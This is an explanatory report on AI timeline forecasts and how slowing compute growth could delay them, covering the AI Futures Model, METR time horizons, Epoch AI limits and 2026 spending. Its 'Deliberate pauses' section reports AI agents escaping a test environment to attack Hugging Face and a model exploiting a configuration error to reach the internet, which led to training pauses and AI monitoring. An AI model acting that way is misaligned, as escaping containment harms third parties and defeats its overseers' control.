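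The simplest forecast extends a straight line through METR's time-horizon results on a logarithmic scale to the date when the horizon reaches, for example, a year of work. It has no compute variable, but its slope reflects compute growth, because the horizon grew during a period when developers increased training compute four- or fivefold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

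The AI Futures Model makes the assumption about compute growth explicit by converting dates into effective compute. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months while effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Each doubling then takes 0.36 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If full automation of coding is ten doublings away, it requires 3.6 more orders of magnitude, which would take 3.3 years at the present pace and 6 years if effective compute growth slows to fourfold a year.

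An error in the estimate of past effective-compute growth changes the forecast date only if growth departs from its past pace. Otherwise, the same wrong number sets both the compute required and the speed of reaching it, so the error cancels out. Extrapolating a time horizon therefore avoids estimating how much compute is equivalent to a brain, but it still requires a reversion date.

### How compute enters the AI Futures Model

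The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, released the model on 31 December 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next important milestone is AGI, which the forecasters now define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

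Compute appears in two places in the equations:

- *E* = *C* × *S*
- d*S*/d*t* = *T* × *X* × *S*^(1 − *β*)
- *X* = (*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*E* is effective compute, *C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency. *T* is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and *X* is the rate at which the company runs experiments. *L* depends on programming labour, human and automated. *K* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so ten times as many chips make *K* about 4.5 times as large. *β* measures how much harder each further improvement becomes, and *a* sets the relative weight of compute and labour.

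A company with more chips therefore gets a bigger training run and faster research. The median value of *ρ* is about −0.15, which makes compute and labour slight complements, so no matter how many programmers the company has, it eventually runs out of chips to test their ideas on. In the December version, the company devoted fixed shares of its compute to training, experiments and running the automated coders.

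METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and approximately follows the AI Futures Model's path after 2030. Thomas Kwa built the simpler model, which has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, to test which of the larger model's conclusions would still hold.

| Year | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
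|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 2030 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 2040 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2050 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 2058 | 1.25 | 37 |

Growth on this path slows a little each year, with no single reversion date, and falls below the Moore's law rate of one doubling every 20 months around 2048. Compute grows about 550-fold from 2030 to 2040, compared with 14,000-fold at the earlier pace. The 550-fold increase averages 1.9-fold a year, close to the 1.8-fold that Cotra assumed from 2025, so the newest and oldest models in this line of work have nearly the same growth in physical compute after 2030.

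Kwa's equation is simpler than the full model's and shows how a slowdown in compute spreads to software. When growth is steady and AI isn't doing any of the research,

growth of *S* = (*α* × growth of labour + *ζ* × growth of compute) / *β*

with every growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. The midpoints of METR's ranges give *α* = 0.21, *ζ* = 0.69 and *β* = 0.65. Each order of magnitude of compute then eventually brings slightly more than one order of magnitude of better software. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and staff doubling, software improves about 3.5-fold a year and effective compute grows 9-fold. When compute growth drops to twofold and staff growth to 10%, as in Kwa's path for 2030, software slows to 2.2-fold and effective compute to 4.3-fold. Automated research pushes these numbers up, and in most of Kwa's simulations it does so before 2030.

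### Which changes came from compute?

The AI Futures Model gave much later dates than the AI 2027 timelines model. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters broke down this five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the growth of the time horizon and similar parameters | 1 year |
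| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The assumed growth rate of compute therefore accounts for part of one of the five years. Counting experiment compute added another year, which reflects a different view of how chips are used rather than how many there will be. The largest part came from correcting errors. The older model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug overstated how much early AI systems speed up research.

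Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal median forecasts for AGI changed less than the model. AI Futures Project compiled these medians up to January 2026, and the last row subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that they reported in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
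| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Very few of the recorded reasons concern compute. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 because AI had improved on tests of mathematics and general knowledge much faster than he expected. He attributed some of his later move to 2038 to Cotra's 2022 revision, which rested mostly on a lower compute requirement. Kokotajlo came closest to a compute reason in February 2025, when he moved from 2027 to 2028. He moved mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work, but he suspected that a slowdown in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) had made him receptive to it.

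AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) brought the dates forward again, through changes that did not affect the compute path. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, the lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

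### The shape of the curve

The most important parameter in the AI Futures Model sets how the effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes with each doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling to take less than the last, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect when he assumed a plain exponential and left his other settings unchanged, which moved the date from 2029 to 2034.

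Part of that delay comes from compute. Compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, so any progress still needed by then takes longer. One of the model's builders also found that takeoff slowed when he delayed the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040. He tried two ways of delaying it, and both times superintelligence followed a little over four years later, compared with under three years in a faster run. He thought slower compute growth was the main cause, though he noted that the settings also changed how efficiently AI automated coding.

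*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, describes a more extreme version of the problem in the AI 2027 timelines model. In the model's accelerating option, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. Such a model responds very little to the data it is supposed to extrapolate. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

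Kwa also doubted that a time horizon of years means much, because it isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace a person for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or with less. He thought the horizons that the December model required, 3 years for Kokotajlo and about 125 for Lifland, were far longer than needed to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the model with them, answered that the horizon is used only to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. He said the team would have liked to set that amount in other ways too but had run out of time.

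Kwa and Lifland also disagreed about how well compute can replace labour. Kwa multiplied compute by labour, and Lifland told him the AI Futures Model avoids this because unlimited compute with a fixed staff would then produce unlimited progress. Kwa didn't find that so implausible. He also pointed out that the ratio of compute to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, so the choice of formula has little effect on the forecast date.

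Kwa's simpler model doesn't use time horizons. He started from software improving fivefold a year, assumed AI could already automate a quarter to a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and let that share rise with effective compute. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. His example of a wall begins with growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, so his confidence depends on the path of compute growth, which forecasters disagree about. He varied the research parameters in his sensitivity analysis but gave only one path for compute.

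### The August 2026 update

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, which Halstead had said they lacked time to do. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

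In the simplest version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Present uplift is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives a date in 2030.

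For revenue, the forecasters used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow soon and used 5- to 7-fold a year as the present rate.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets a target for effective compute, and the same equations and assumed growth in chips then determine when the leading company reaches it. He also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. The forecasters judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, up from 65% in April. A 75% pace would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

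The dates became slightly earlier overall. A reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was now less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The forecasters said their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without deliberate slowdowns.

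The updated model simulates the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets the forecasters calculate the effects of a policy that restricts training compute. The update kept the compute growth path from December 2025. Halstead called that path rough and said he had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure than it assumes.

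## When do forecasters now expect compute growth to slow, and why?

Most current estimates put the slowdown between 2027 and 2030. On present trends, training runs will become as long as makes sense in about 2029, and the supply of power and chips will probably allow today's growth until about the same time. A lack of money could end that growth sooner, because three of the four largest builders of data centres now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. But the spending slowdown that Cotra forecast for 2025 has not happened.

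### Runs that cannot get much longer

Longer runs have supplied part of the growth in training compute, but beyond about a year they stop being worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when this source of growth will run out by comparing two trends:

- **Actual training compute.** Epoch AI took 42 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 4.8 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6.
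- **Compute for a one-year run on the same chips.** For the 19 models with known run lengths, Epoch AI divided training compute by run length to get the speed of the hardware, then multiplied by the number of seconds in a year. The result grew 3.2 times a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

Actual compute is smaller than the one-year figure but grows faster (4.8 times a year against 3.2), so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each year. The two trends meet in March 2029, when the largest runs would last a full year. That date implies a gap in mid-2025 of about 4.6-fold, or a run of about 80 days. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on resampled data and got a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Extending the growth in run length directly, at 1.4 times a year, also gives 2029, but with an interval from 2026 to 2036.

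The date when the two trends meet depends only moderately on the assumed limit on run length. If developers accepted three-year runs, the trends would meet in 2031. Epoch AI has calculated that runs longer than six months make no sense if hardware and algorithms keep improving quickly and investment keeps growing quickly. With that limit, the trends would meet in mid-2027.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the hardware behind it. If that hardware's computing power grows 3.2 times a year, the doubling time of training compute would lengthen from 5.3 months to 7.2. The slowdown could be sharper, because Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows 2.4 times a year. The two figures should measure the same thing, and with only 19 models the interval is wide enough to include both.

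A developer could compensate by buying chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use grows only 2.3-fold a year, so a developer would have to double its share of the world's chips every year to keep training compute growing 4.8-fold a year without longer runs.

### Longer waits for bigger clusters

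Larger clusters take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated how the time between planning a model and releasing it depends on how much the developer invests in compute.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 0.5 |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 |
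| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Epoch AI argues that this slows growth because investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Real investors are not certain of the returns, unlike the planner in GATE, who might invest trillions at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

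OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, an amount that was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, the total would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Adjusting for lead times, Epoch AI puts the date around 2035.

A one-year wait per tenfold increase can cause a five-year delay, even though $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two orders of magnitude, because the added time accumulates. If growth comes in 2.2-fold steps, each step is about a third of an order of magnitude and takes a third of a year longer than the one before. The first step takes a year and the fifth takes 2.4 years, by which time compute is growing only 1.4-fold a year. On this reconstruction, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in late 2034, close to Epoch AI's date.

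The result is sensitive to the slope, and Epoch AI is inconsistent about it. In its caveats, Epoch AI describes the increase as eight months per order of magnitude and calls four months plausible. In the same reconstruction, eight months gives mid-2033 and four months gives early 2032.

Some builders also move much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

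The argument concerns a company's total compute, but Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share. OpenAI's final training runs used about 10% of its research compute in 2024, so raising that to 40% would quadruple the largest run without any new chips. At a growth rate of 4.8 times a year, that equals a little under a year of growth.

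Spending in 2026 has not followed the cautious pattern. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times its 2025 total. Companies are also committing money long before they can see the returns. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Long waits may still slow compute growth, but so far buyers have responded by ordering earlier.

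### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. After considering four limits, it concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then.

| Limit | Supply Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
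| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. By 2030, chips might do four times as much work for the same energy, less precise arithmetic might double that, and runs might last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

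Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of US data centres would grow from about 40 gigawatts to as much as 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run could draw 8 gigawatts. Any developer willing to pay could add more, since new power supplies would cost about 40% as much as the chips and take three to five years to arrange.

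This estimate now looks cautious. It implies 10 gigawatts, a third of 30, but OpenAI internally forecasts that its own capacity will reach the low double digits in 2027, three years earlier. That capacity is still only planned, although outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

The ceilings from chips and data are higher but very uncertain. Chip output depends mainly on packaging and memory, the steps Dean later used for AI 2027. The web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Images, audio and video might triple the usable total, and AI-generated text could add more.

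Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because in each training step signals take time to pass through the whole network and back, however many chips share the work. Developers can process more examples per step, but beyond a certain number the extra examples teach the model little, so larger models still need many steps in sequence. The resulting limit on training compute is at least 15 times the compute of the feasible run.

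A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 4.8 a year, it would reach that level in about spring 2029. If power limits training across several sites to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the bottom of the estimated range, growth would stall in late 2027.

The 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found no compelling reason for the trend to end before 2030. It expects the largest models of that year to use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. According to Epoch AI, the most credible causes of an earlier change are a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of much of AI research, which would probably speed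 up progress.

A training run can cost much less than a $200 billion cluster because the cluster trains many models over several years. Epoch AI puts the amortised cost of each model in the billions of dollars. Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP applied to a single run, so on Epoch AI's projection, spending per run would still be far below the cap in 2030.

### The chips that other companies use

Leading AI companies have been able to grow their computing power faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer whose compute quadruples each year while the world's triples increases its share by a third each year.

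In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how long this growth could last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share would reach 40% by mid-2028 and about 80% by the end of 2030. Growth would have to slow sooner if Google, Meta and xAI grew as fast. The five companies' AI labs probably used somewhat less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and at that pace they would use nearly all of it by about mid-2028.

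From then on, the leading companies could increase their compute only as fast as total chip production grew. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, with FLOP per dollar improving 1.49-fold, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold every year. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. It expects progress to continue, because even constant spending adds new chips each year and researchers can train better models on the chips they have.

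A single training run can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's installed capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest runs used about 2.5% of that capacity during training. If the hardware used for these runs grows 3.2-fold a year and the world's stock grows 2.3-fold, their share will reach 10% in late 2029. Davidson thought 10% was about the most that one run could use.

### What companies spent in 2026

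Spending on the largest training run grows about 1.4-fold a year in Cotra's slow phase, and world spending on compute grows 1.25-fold a year in Davidson's. Total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft has grown much faster, reaching over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Most of the money went into chips and data centres.

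| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2026, companies' guidance | $720 billion to $740 billion | 1.7-fold a year since 2024 |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's forecast | about $1 trillion | 1.4-fold |
| 2027, Bank of America's upper estimate | $1.16 trillion | 1.6-fold |

The Bank of America figure comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) and may cover more than these four companies, which would make its growth rate too high. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. But both 2027 forecasts imply slower growth than in the past two years. With FLOP per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, the computing power this money buys would grow 2- to 2.4-fold in 2027, compared with about 2.5-fold now.

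Total capital spending on AI is close to 3% of US GDP a year, according to Epoch AI. Cotra puts the total cost of the Apollo programme at 3.6% of one year's GDP. If the four companies' spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's US GDP. The older models were therefore wrong about when spending would slow, but their reason for expecting a slowdown still holds.

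The spending figures do not show that individual training runs have become as expensive as the older models predicted. They include spending on research, serving customers and ordinary cloud computing as well as training, and no developer has published the cost of its latest large run.

### Who pays for the next step

Until recently the large technology companies could pay for data centres from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, compared with $36.4 billion left over a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft still had cash left over. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet,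 Meta and three of their competitors also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

These are the sums that Cotra thought a single company might raise by 2040 for a transformative model. Outside investors can refuse to provide the money, and they have become more nervous. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day after its results, partly because of its heavy spending and partly because investors worried that AI was taking users away from Google's search business (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's shares rose after it reported 48% growth in its cloud business. It lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply.

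Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is among those who expect revenue to cover the cost. He believes the company's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Epoch AI similarly argued in 2025 that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year and, at that rate, would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the clusters Epoch projected.

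The best evidence for this case is Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 ahead of a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
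| Of which serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Of which training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. Growth in compute spending may overstate growth in compute, though. Epoch AI noted in May that strong demand had raised the price of renting an AI chip by about 30% during the year.

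Anthropic has also committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Of this, $417 billion is for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting up to 20 years. Reuters reported, from an earlier draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of its commitments whether or not it used the capacity (cited in IBTimes UK, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*). Such contracts make a sudden fall in compute unlikely, since the bills continue even if revenue falls.

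The contracts don't guarantee further growth at the present rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's second-quarter revenue and about 4.6 times its second-quarter compute spending, both annualized. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so the five deals would cover only a little more than one year of that growth.

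Revenue growth also has a limit. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from the second-quarter rate of $46 billion, it would exceed $1.2 trillion a year by mid-2029, about 1% of world output. AI would by then have to be doing a substantial part of the world's paid work. Forecasters can consistently expect compute to keep growing into the 2030s without slowing only if they expect AI to do that much work soon.

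Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher in the second group, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, according to a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum. The central estimates for run length, power and chips don't imply a slowdown that early, but financing could cause one. The 2027 spending forecasts are consistent with a mild version of his view, since spending would still rise by hundreds of billions of dollars but at a lower rate. For Ord to be clearly right, growth in training compute would also have to slow, and developers can postpone that by giving their largest runs more of the chips they already have.

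### Deliberate pauses

Cotra, Epoch AI and Davidson all modelled slowdowns caused by the cost or supply of compute. In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models because it was worried about their behaviour.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, but still held back some smaller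 experiments.

The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October.

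The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If training compute would otherwise grow 4.8-fold in a year, losing 25 days would reduce that to about 4.3-fold, assuming OpenAI never catches up. It could catch up quickly, because a pause in training doesn't stop the delivery of chips. The pauses probably set OpenAI back more than the dates suggest, since some work stayed on hold for longer and OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

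One permanent consequence is that OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's training, it would set compute growth back by about six weeks at the present rate, more than the two pauses combined.

Longer pauses are possible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Fitzgerald also made his trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 conditional on no serious "pacing" of the AI market. A six-month halt would leave the largest training run at less than half the size it would otherwise have reached, until developers caught up using chips they had bought during the halt.

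## How many years does a compute slowdown add?

A compute slowdown could add anywhere from almost no time to more than twenty years to a forecast. The delay depends on how much progress remains when growth slows, and on whether AI software can keep improving without more chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that software can't. On that assumption, AI that completes month-long programming tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Other researchers think AI could soon do its own research well enough to keep software improving on a fixed stock of chips, in which case a slowdown would cause a much shorter delay.

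### Why the horizon would follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from two trends. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and OpenAI's R&D compute, which covers experiments as well as training, had also grown at a steady rate. Two equations connect them:

- *H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)
- d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*H* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon, and *k* is a constant. *R* is the input to research, which the paper sets equal to experiment compute. *λ* measures how much extra progress a larger input brings, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder, as in the AI Futures Model.

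Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, *k* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *R* stays fixed while *A* rises, that rate falls towards zero. It holds steady only if *R*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*, which means that

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *R*

with growth in orders of magnitude a year. Whitfill and his co-authors also assume that experiments and training keep constant shares of R&D compute, so *R* and *C* both grow at the same rate *g*. Effective compute then grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*, and

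growth of *H* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, *γ* must have been constant over those years. If it stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth. A forecaster doesn't need to know *γ*, *λ* or *β*, because the past growth rates contain their combined effect:

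future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

The paper tests whether *γ* is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. After allowing for differences between families and between benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened for the largest models, partly because Llama models of every size were trained on the same amount of text. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%. But the test covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmark scores, so they claim only that the result is consistent with their theory.

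### The delays for particular horizons

Whitfill and his co-authors cite Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* as one reason to expect a slowdown. To estimate its size, they use OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030 and assume that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its previous rate until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, growth stays at its 2029–30 rate.

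| Horizon | Success rate | Returns to effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | constant | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | constant | 4 years |
| One month | 80% | constant | 7 years |
| One week | 50% | diminishing | 7 years |

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to grow to reach a given length, and all of the extra growth falls in the slow years. The last row accounts for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data by using a curve on which each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage than the one before. On this curve, the delay for a one-week horizon more than triples. The main figures are therefore too low if returns diminish and too high if they increase.

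Including human researchers in the calculation changes the result little. Even if labour gets two-thirds of the weight in research and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would remove about 90% of horizon growth. This version counts only human staff, though, which grows slowly.

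Events since 2024 fit the model less well. The horizon has been doubling about every 4 months, but compute growth has not sped up to match. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the faster trend, credits the growing use of reinforcement learning, which took up only a fraction of training compute. It concludes that AI capabilities depend less on compute than the paper implies. This is a fair objection to a model in which the two growth rates must move together. But a one-time gain from a new training method would produce the same data, and the essay's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

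The faster trend also shortens the delays. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, which doubles every 4 months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a working month as 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long. Reaching a one-month horizon therefore takes log₂(10.4) = 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. If compute growth halves at once, the doubling time becomes 8 months and the wait grows to about 27 months. If compute growth halves after a year, three of the 3.4 doublings are complete by then, and the delay is about six weeks.

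### Does software progress need more compute?

Nearly half of the predicted slowdown in horizon growth comes from slower software progress. The paper takes *λ*/*β* to be about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as compute grows, and a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter.

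Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same research equation but let *R* stand for AI researchers instead of experiment compute. They assume that AI can do all of the research, and that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more copies or better ones. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

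growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Software progress accelerates on fixed hardware if the return to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, exceeds 1, because each improvement then speeds up the next one. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

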